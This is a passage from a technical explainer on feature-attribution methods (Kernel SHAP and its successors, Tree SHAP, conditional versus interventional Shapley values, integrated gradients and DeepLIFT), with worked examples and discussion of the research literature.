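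Comparing Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling is fair because both methods estimate Shapley values. LIME was not designed to estimate them, so its different results show that the choice of kernel matters but don't show that LIME is wrong.

Lundberg and Lee then ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 30 people learned how the sickness score works and divided the patient's 2 points between fever and cough. In the second, 52 people read about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them gets on a set of questions. The men get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earn $5. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and nothing. The second man gets $2 because that is the average of the $4 he adds if he joins before the first man and the nothing he adds if he joins after. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with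 LIME in the first study or DeepLIFT in the second.

The two studies are evidence that Shapley values match how people share out credit in two tiny examples. But the participants already knew exactly how each model worked, and the second task was about dividing money, the kind of problem the Shapley value was designed for. Neither study tested whether SHAP helps people understand a model they don't already understand. The paper also shows only the most common answer in each study, so readers can't see how much people disagreed.

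The last test used a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Each method selected 20 percent of the pixels in an image of an 8, and Lundberg and Lee masked those pixels to push the network towards reading a 3. They ran SHAP and LIME with 50,000 samples each and had LIME treat each pixel as its own patch. Over 20 images, methods closer to Shapley values shifted the network's output further. Unlike the studies of human intuition, this test measures an effect on the model, but it covers only one network, one pair of digits and 20 images.

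### Better estimates from the same number of runs

Musco and Witter further improved Kernel SHAP's sampling, which draws very small and very large coalitions too often. Their method, Leverage SHAP, first picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a coalition of that size. For a fixed accuracy, the number of model runs it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features n, roughly as n log n. Over eight datasets, its error was about half that of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP.

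*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces the additive formula with boosted trees. Its method, Regression MSR, trains the trees to predict each coalition's value, computes the trees' Shapley values quickly, and then uses sampling to correct the trees' errors. Its error can be 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few samples, the trees fit poorly and Kernel SHAP is more accurate.

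Two papers from 2026 explain why sampling coalitions together with their complements works so well, which had puzzled researchers for years. *PolySHAP* adds terms for interactions between features to Kernel SHAP's formula. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that Kernel SHAP with paired samples already gives the same answer as a formula with a term for every pair of features. A method must therefore model interactions among three or more features to do better, but with 60 or more features there are too many of these to include, so the gains are modest.

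In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) found the general reason, which is that Shapley values depend only on the difference between a coalition's worth and its complement's. In the sickness example, fever alone and cough alone are complements and both score 5, so their difference is zero and the fives cancel. Their method, OddSHAP, ignores everything that doesn't affect this difference and models only the most important of the remaining interactions. With 10,000 samples, its error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

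With a smaller budget of about 100 model runs per feature, the picture is more mixed. This table gives each method's squared error relative to Leverage SHAP, calculated from the errors that Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues report:

| Method | Film-review text, 14 features | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
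| Regression MSR | 0.4 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| OddSHAP | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Testing on tree models may make some of these methods look more accurate than they are. Researchers need exact Shapley values to measure an estimator's error, and for models with many features they usually compute those values with Tree SHAP, so most of the large tests use tree models. That favours an estimator like Regression MSR, which is also built from trees.

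All these methods estimate the same quantity more accurately or with less computation, but none of them helps the user decide what a missing feature means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Kernel SHAP's correctness depends on how the user defines the value of a coalition, so it can still estimate the wrong quantity very precisely.

### Whether rules for sharing payoffs suit explanations

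Arguments for SHAP rely heavily on its axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that requirements that make sense for dividing a payoff among players may not make sense for explaining a model. Because features, unlike players, have no claim to a fair share, an axiom needs some other justification, such as helping the person who reads the explanation.

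They mainly criticize additivity, quoting a game theory textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They agree that Shapley values work well for a linear model with independent features, where each feature gets its weight times its distance from the average. But if a model multiplies together independent features that each average zero, its expected output is zero whenever any feature is missing. Only the full set of features can have a nonzero value, so all the features get equal shares of the output. With inputs of 10, 2 and 0.1, the output is 2 and each feature gets ⅔, although one input is a hundred times larger than another.

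Young's proof offers a partial reply, since it derives the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Someone who rejects additivity must therefore also reject consistency, symmetry or efficiency. This makes the axioms harder to dismiss one at a time, but it does not answer the multiplication example, because the Shapley values are the same whichever axioms are used to derive them. A defender could also argue that equal shares are right in that example because the output needs every feature. Whether equal shares are a good explanation depends on what the reader wanted to know.

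Another problem is that the attributions depend on which features are counted as players. Suppose that knowing an applicant's income, debt, or both would raise the expected score by 6 points. Income and debt then get 3 points each. Now suppose the bank's data contain a second column that always equals debt, and the explanation counts it as a feature. If the method infers missing values from known ones, each of the three columns gets 2 points. Income's share falls from 3 points to 2 and debt's total rises from 3 to 4, even though every real applicant gets the same score as before. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could disagree in this way if one includes a close stand-in for a sensitive feature.

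As a remedy, Frye and colleagues had proposed in 2019 averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If the second column is a consequence of debt, it gets nothing, because debt always joins before it. Income still gets only 2 points and debt gets 4, because debt joins before income in two of the three remaining orders. The remedy also gives up symmetry and makes the shares depend on what the user knows about causes. Kumar and colleagues consider that dependence a significant limitation. It could equally be an advantage, since a bank that knows one column is copied from another has good reason to use that knowledge.

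Explanations can also mislead people about what to do. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Any change in x would lower the score, but this person might reasonably conclude from their above-average x and large positive attribution that a higher x would raise it.

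Merrick and Taly, also in 2019, suggested making the comparison explicit, so that each explanation shows why an applicant got this score rather than the score of a chosen reference applicant. This makes the attributions easier to interpret, but they are still not advice about what to change, because the Shapley value averages over many changes, and changing one feature to the reference value is only one of them.

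Three papers from 2023 instead criticize Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that explains the prediction and from which nothing can be dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for true-or-false functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because game theory counts every coalition, while an explanation should leave out some sets of features.

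These results are decisive only if one accepts that definition of relevance, which is all or nothing, whereas a Shapley value is an average. A small change to the sickness score shows how much the two can differ. If a patient with both symptoms scores 0 instead of 2, and the healthy patient remains the baseline, each symptom gets the average of +5 and −5, which is zero. This is a correct division of the total, because there are no points to share. But curing either symptom would raise the patient's score from 0 to 5, so it would be wrong to conclude from the two zeros that the model ignores fever and cough.

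## SHAP for tree models and the meaning of a missing feature

Tree SHAP computes Shapley values for tree ensembles without Kernel SHAP's sampling, which matters because so many companies use these models. Business data usually comes in tables whose columns, such as income and debt, each mean something on their own. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports that trees consistently beat standard neural networks on such tables, while neural networks do better on images, speech and text. In the paper's tests on three medical datasets, boosted trees were more accurate than both neural networks and linear models. The paper also cites a survey in which four of the five model types data scientists used most involved trees.

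### Cough matters more and gets less credit

Libraries for tree ensembles already reported which features mattered to the model as a whole, using gain and split count. Gain is the total reduction in training error from splits on a feature, and split count is the number of those splits. In a 2014 blog post, Ando Saabas had proposed a method for explaining single predictions. It follows one input down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split.

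*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that all three methods can give a feature less credit when the model relies on it more. The paper's example uses two small trees that predict risk from fever and cough, with the same number of training patients in each of the four leaves.

| Fever | Cough | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
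| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Tree B gives the same scores as tree A plus 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in tree B than in tree A. Tree A splits on fever first, and tree B splits on cough first.

Tree A's average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, knowing about the fever raises it to 40, and knowing about the cough as well raises it to 80, so the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40. SHAP also considers the opposite order, in which cough gets 20 and fever 40, and averages the two, giving each symptom 30.

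Tree B's average output is 25. Cough raises it to 50 and fever then raises it to 90, so the Saabas method gives cough 25 and fever 40. In the opposite order, fever adds 20 and cough adds 45. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives cough 35 and fever 30.

The same leaves also determine the measures for the whole model, with gain taken as the fall in mean squared error:

| | Fever, tree A | Cough, tree A | Fever, tree B | Cough, tree B |
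|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, this patient | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas, this patient | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Cough loses credit in three of the five rows because its split has moved from the bottom of the tree to the top. Training algorithms tend to put the most informative feature at the top, so the bias often reduces the credit given to the features that matter most. Permutation importance correctly ranks cough above fever in tree B.

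The bias shrinks when many trees split on features in different orders. Lundberg and colleagues proved in 2019 that Saabas values equal SHAP values for an infinite ensemble of completely random, fully grown trees with yes-or-no features. Real ensembles don't meet these conditions because they are finite and their trees are not completely random.

### Sending every subset down the tree

Computing SHAP values for a tree requires its expected output when only some features are known. At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the branch that matches the input. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights their outputs by the share of training records that went each way. Doing this for every subset of M features, in T trees with up to L leaves each, takes O(TL2^M) time.

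Tree SHAP processes all the feature subsets in one pass through the tree. At a split on debt, subsets that include debt follow the applicant's branch, while the others follow both branches, weighted by the share of training records in each. The algorithm keeps a separate total for each subset size because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. If a feature appears twice on a path, the algorithm undoes the first split's effect on the totals before applying the second. At each leaf, it removes the path's features one at a time to calculate how much each changed the weight reaching that leaf.

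In tree A, only the leaf worth 80 contributes. The share of the flow that reaches it is ¼ if neither symptom is known, ½ if one is known and 1 if both are. Knowing about the fever adds ¼ if the cough is unknown and ½ if the cough is known. The average is ⅜, so the fever's attribution is ⅜ of 80, or 30.

A path of depth D contains at most D different features, and removing each one takes up to D steps, so the total time is O(TLD²). For a model with 100 features and trees of depth 10, the factor 2^M is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report that explaining a model of this size with 1,000 trees takes 0.08 seconds.

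Model-agnostic sampling is much slower than the tree-specific method. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to reach similar precision.

Tree SHAP soon became available without the SHAP library. XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, was using the Saabas method to explain single predictions when Lundberg and Lee added Tree SHAP to it, as described in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). By 2018, both XGBoost and LightGBM included the algorithm.

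### Separating a feature's own effect from its interactions

A single number per feature mixes the feature's own effect with its interactions. SHAP interaction values separate them. For two features, the interaction is

v(both) − v(fever) − v(cough) + v(neither)

where v is the expected output when the model knows the features in brackets. In tree A this is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom gets half of it, so its 30 points consist of 20 for its own effect and 10 for the interaction. In tree B the interaction is again 20. Fever's own effect is still 20, but cough's has risen to 25, so the breakdown identifies exactly what changed between the trees. With more features, the method averages this difference over subsets of the others.

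Interaction values also address an earlier objection about the sickness score, that each symptom gets 1 point whether the symptoms' effects add up or work against each other. With a healthy patient as the baseline, the interaction is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8. Each symptom's 1 point is then the sum of 5 for its own effect and −4 for its half of the interaction.

Computing values for all pairs of features means running Tree SHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature present and once with it absent. This multiplies the time by roughly the number of features.

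### Summary and dependence plots

Fast explanations make it practical to explain a whole dataset and plot the results. A SHAP summary plot has a row for each feature, with the most important at the top, and each row has a dot for every person. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that person, and its colour shows whether the feature's own value is high or low.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee trained a model to predict risk of death using data from 9,932 people followed for up to 20 years. Age had the largest overall effect on predicted risk. Blood pressure had little effect for most people but a large effect for a minority, which a bar chart of averages would not show.

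A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail. Each dot is again a person, with blood pressure on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. People with the same blood pressure can have different SHAP values, and colouring the dots by age shows that the model adds more risk for high blood pressure in younger people. A partial dependence plot would average the model's predictions into a single line and hide this difference. The SHAP plot describes only the model, but it is easily misread as evidence about what high blood pressure does to the body.

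Tree SHAP can also divide up a model's error among its input features. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but a plot of the error attributed to one room showed when it began. Another plot revealed a real, previously unnoticed fault, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's record system.

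### A feature the model never uses

All these calculations need a rule for what the model outputs when a feature is missing. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data. Both are 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the average output is 0.5. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. How that 0.5 is divided between the features depends on what the rule gives as the output when only x₂ is known.

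Conditional values average the model's output over records that match the known feature values. Every record with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so knowing x₂ raises the expected output to 1. Either feature adds 0.5 when it is revealed first and nothing when it is revealed second, so each gets the average, 0.25.

The interventional method instead fills in x₁ from records drawn at random, regardless of x₂. Knowing x₂ then leaves the expected output at 0.5, so x₁ gets a SHAP value of 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

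*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example to argue for interventional values. It distinguishes an applicant's real debt from the number that goes into the program. Someone can change the number without changing the applicant, so explaining the program doesn't require knowing how debt and income affect each other in the world. On this view, giving 0.25 to x₂ is a mistake. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent it, because x₂ changes the expected output under the conditional rule.

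Lundberg and Lee used interventional values only to approximate conditional ones, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional values are the correct ones and warn against trying to bring them closer to the conditional values.

Janzing and colleagues credit Sundararajan and Najmi with showing earlier in 2019 that conditional Shapley values can give credit to unimportant features. Sundararajan and Najmi mainly considered comparisons with one fixed baseline input. They also objected to averaging over data, because if a model adds two features together, equal values of the two can get unequal credit when one feature has a lower average. Janzing and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a value further from its average does more to make the output unusual.

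Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional values in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want the value of a subset to be the best guess at the model's output given only those features. Under squared error, that guess is the conditional average. Features in real data are rarely independent, and knowing an applicant's debt helps predict their income. Interventional averaging discards this information and runs the model on unrealistic cases, such as the borrower who earns 15 and owes 500.

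Aas and colleagues report that their conditional estimates are more accurate than those of Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP when features are dependent. But they measure accuracy against the conditional values, so their experiments can't show which definition is right. Aas and colleagues also say that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. For the bank's formula, each feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, however strongly income and debt are correlated, and many people would call that the correct explanation.

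They also suggest grouping dependent features and reporting one total per group. In the x₁ and x₂ example, the total is 0.5 under either definition.

An auditor may want an explanation to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose x₂ is an applicant's sex and x₁ is a close proxy for it. An interventional value of zero for x₂ would correctly reflect that the formula doesn't use sex, but it could hide the proxy's effect. Kumar and colleagues call this the "indirect influence" debate and note that some researchers consider it an advantage of conditional values that they credit such features.

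Chen and colleagues took a middle position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) summarises their argument as saying that interventional values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and the choice depends on the application. This seems right for the x₁ and x₂ example, where both answers are correct but describe different things. A bank looking for a bug in its scoring program needs to know which inputs the program uses, so interventional values suit it better, although the extrapolation problem remains.

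### The tree's own answer

The original Tree SHAP weights each branch by the number of training records that passed through it, a method researchers call path-dependent SHAP. This follows neither rule exactly. It accounts for some of the dependence between features, and the order of the splits determines how much.

As an extreme case, suppose half of tree A's training patients had both symptoms and half had neither. The average output is then 40, so a patient with both symptoms has 40 points to divide between them. Conditional and interventional values both give each symptom 20. In the path-dependent calculation, knowing that the patient has a fever raises the expected output to 80, because every training patient with a fever also had a cough. Knowing only about the cough leaves it at 40, because the tree splits on fever first and still averages the two branches equally. Fever therefore gets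 all 40 points and cough gets none. If the tree split on cough first, cough would get all 40, even though no patient's score would change.

Averaging over many trees with different split orders would reduce this effect but might not remove it. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that path-dependent SHAP can explain equivalent trees differently, but say it is still the most widely used version for trees because it is fast. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional rule the most common for SHAP in general.

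Tree SHAP was path-dependent by default in the 2019 paper, but the SHAP library later switched to interventional values. Its documentation cites Janzing and colleagues on how to handle dependent features. Since version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, the default has been "auto". According to the documentation, this means interventional values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. Two analysts can therefore get different kinds of explanation for the same model if only one of them supplies background data. shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, uses path-dependent values by default.

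### Compared with whom?

Interventional values also depend on which records serve as background data. With tree A and a patient who has both symptoms, each symptom gets 30 points if the background contains the four symptom combinations in equal numbers. If it contains only healthy patients, each gets 40. If half the background patients have both symptoms and half have neither, each gets 20. A bank would similarly have to choose whether to compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those it approved.

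The size of the background matters too, because a small random sample makes the averages noisy. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 records and notes that running time grows in proportion to the number of records. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in 2019.

Newer algorithms make much larger backgrounds practical. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, turn each leaf into a rule about which features must be present or missing for an input to reach it. If a leaf worth 4 requires age to be present and blood sugar to be missing, age gets +2 and blood sugar gets −2. Their program, WOODELF, combines these rules across the whole background. It explained 3 million records against a background of 5 million in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. A bank could now use its entire loan history as the background,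 but it would still have to decide whether to include the applicants it refused.

### Exact answers since 2025

Conditional values have no comparable shortcut. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) study tree ensembles that predict a number, with the distribution of features taken from a dataset. They prove that interventional values can be computed in polynomial time but that conditional values are NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Anyone who agrees with Aas and colleagues will therefore generally have to accept approximations. For ensembles in which the trees vote on a class, even interventional values are NP-hard.

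*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise by Frye and colleagues, which computes interventional values using only realistic combinations of features.

A 2022 algorithm, Linear TreeSHAP, cut the time needed to compute path-dependent values to O(LD) per tree (*TreeGrad-Ranker*, 2026). On one text-classification task, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measured 43 milliseconds per prediction for Linear TreeSHAP and 341 for the original algorithm. But rounding errors can affect Linear TreeSHAP, and Wettenstein and colleagues found that the original also becomes unstable when trees are more than 32 levels deep.

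Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes a feature's expected contribution when each of the other features is present with probability p, then averages it over all p from 0 to 1. For fever in tree A, the contribution is 20 if the cough is unknown and 40 if it is known, so the expected contribution is 20 + 20p, which averages 30. For larger trees, evaluating the expected contribution at eight values of p is accurate enough in practice.

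On 12 XGBoost models, the method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.8. For interactions between pairs of features, the median was about 13 times as fast. XGBoost has replaced the original algorithm with it. The SHAP library calls XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so its users will also get the faster method. Their results will still depend on the order of the splits.

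## Gradient-based attribution for neural networks: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM

Tree SHAP is fast because it exploits the structure of trees. Neural networks allow a different shortcut, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every input at once. But gradients understate an input's importance where the output has levelled off, as with the applicant so deep in debt that owing another thousand makes little difference to the output.

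The smallest example of this failure is a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the most common non-linear function in neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. Raising x from 0 to 2 increases the output by 1, and since x is the only input, the whole increase should be attributed to it. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0 because the function is flat there, a problem researchers call saturation.

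Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, doesn't help, because an input of 2 times a gradient of 0 is still 0. It can also greatly overstate an input's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives x a contribution of 10.1.

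### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated gradients, a method from three Google researchers, averages the gradient over a range of inputs instead of taking it at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution of input i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

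IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradient is 1 at two of them and the attribution is 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The attributions should add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so a user can compare the two and add points if they differ too much. The method needs no change to the network, only repeated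 calls to a gradient function that every deep-learning library has, which made it easy to include in toolkits such as Captum.

Sundararajan and colleagues tested integrated gradients on five networks. On a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the method picked out sensible phrases such as "how many", but also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The most convincing result came from a chemistry network, where several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The researchers investigated and confirmed, independently of the attributions, that a flaw in the network's design made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. For the image networks, the evidence is only that the pictures look more sensible than gradient maps.

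### Axioms instead of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could show which attribution method is best. One standard test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score drops. But the score may drop because the altered image is unlike the training images. Another test measures how much attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object, so a method does worse when it correctly attributes a prediction to the background. They therefore judged methods by axioms, as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP.

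The two main axioms are sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this in the saturation example. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Integrated gradients also satisfies the dummy, linearity and completeness axioms familiar from Shapley values, where completeness is called efficiency.

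The resemblance arises because economists had used the same formula since the 1970s to share the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Their method, called Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, extends Shapley's idea to players who can participate partially. An ordinary Shapley value switches each feature to its actual value in one step, whereas Aumann-Shapley raises all the demands together, in proportion.

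Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree, as they do for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, when the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Along the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is always smaller, so the output equals x₁ and integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value instead switches each feature from its baseline to its input value in one step. The output stays at 0 until both have switched, so the second feature to switch is credited with the full increase, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems fair. The first is more useful for finding which input limited the output, and the second for finding which inputs had to be above zero.

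The amount of computation required is less subjective. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so evaluating even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### A uniqueness claim that needed repair

To argue for a straight-line path, Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along any path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry, giving equal attributions to interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines.

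Attributions can depend on the path along which gradients are integrated. For the product x₁x₂, a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes ½ to each input. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before increasing x₂ attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero.

Both claims turned out to be false as stated. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that the symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs start at the same value and end at the same value. Otherwise, as in a move from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the path need not be straight. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. They also note that the method is sometimes undefined. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where its inputs are equal, and they are equal at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

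The first claim relied on a theorem from cost sharing, which assumes that serving more demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as well as rise. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that without those restrictions, methods using paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, whereas the theorem covers only paths on which each input moves steadily in one direction. To exclude paths that double back, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move towards their actual values.

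Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved several correct versions of the uniqueness claim. Each needs an extra requirement that singles out integrated gradients:

- Among methods that follow one steady path, it is the only one that preserves symmetry and gives the same attributions after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.
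- With the units rule, linearity, completeness and non-decreasing positivity, it is the only method with proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input gets credit in proportion to its size.
- With linearity, completeness and dummy, it is the only method with symmetric monotonicity. If one input's gradient is everywhere at least as large as another's, the first gets at least as much credit per unit of change. This version covers smooth functions, and networks with ReLUs need a slightly different condition.
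- It is the only method that divides the credit for a product according to the powers in it and behaves consistently when polynomials approximate the model. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, x₁ gets 100/101 of the credit, whereas Shapley values split it equally.

The mathematics is now sound, but the requirements are less obvious than the original ones. Proportionality makes sense for investors who all put in dollars, but less sense for an applicant's income and years in the job, which are measured in different units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one attribution method is best for everything.

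Other researchers have deliberately used paths that are not straight. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) follows curves determined by the network. Both papers include proofs that their paths preserve symmetry in the cases they consider. The 2025 paper still cites the 2017 theorem, but adds that other paths may preserve symmetry for a particular function.

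### The black ball

None of these axioms determines the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one that contains no signal and for which the model's score is near zero. For images they use a black image, and for text a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual word.

With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets zero attribution whatever the network does with it, because each attribution includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the ball never appears in the map because the attributions are multiplied by the input.

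Suppose, to make this concrete, that the network's score is the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the ball. With black as 0 and white as 1, the photograph scores 1. The gradient is +1 for the background and −1 for the ball everywhere, so the attributions are easy to work out:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Ball | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |
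| Mid-grey | 0 | ½ | ½ |

All three baselines score exactly zero, so all three pass the recommended check, yet the map shows only the background with the first baseline, a black image, and only the ball with the second, a white one. Both maps are correct relative to their baselines, since the photograph's background is brighter than the black image and its ball is darker than the white one.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn list several ways to address the problem. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the maps for a black and a white baseline. Erion and colleagues object that networks never see plain black or white images in training, and average over real training images instead. Others have tried blurred images and random noise. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also favours averaging over several baselines, because a single one can bias the result.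 Averaging makes the map less dependent on one arbitrary colour, but the user then has to choose which images to average over, much as a bank using SHAP has to choose whom to compare its applicant with.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje) gets a similar result in a single backward pass. It first runs the network on a reference input, which serves as a baseline, and records every unit's activation. It then runs the network on the actual input and traces the difference in output back to the differences between the two inputs.

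At a linear layer, DeepLIFT multiplies each incoming difference by its weight. At a non-linear unit, the Rescale rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. This ratio, called a multiplier, replaces the gradient used in ordinary backpropagation. In the saturation example, moving x from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = ½, and x gets the full credit of 1, although the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

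*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares DeepLIFT with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along the path, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and multiplies the averages together. A product of averages generally differs from the average of a product, but the two methods gave similar results in most of the paper's experiments.

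The approximation fails when a network multiplies two signals, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) as an example. At (2, 1), with a reference of zero, the output is 1, but DeepLIFT in their formulation attributes 1 to each input, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients attributes ¾ to x₁ and ¼ to x₂.

A network can compute the smaller of two numbers with a single ReLU, as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the ReLU's input falls from 0 to −2 but its output stays at 0. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule therefore gives the ReLU a multiplier of zero and attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁ and none to x₂, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because the minimum depends on both inputs.

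DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative influences separately. Here x₁ raises the ReLU's input by 1 and x₂ lowers it by 3. Applied first, the increase raises the ReLU's output by 1. Applied second, it has no effect, so its average effect is +½. By the same reasoning, the decrease averages −½. Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output, x₁ gets 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ gets ½. These match the Shapley values because the rule in effect does a small Shapley calculation inside each unit. Deep SHAP builds on the same backward pass.

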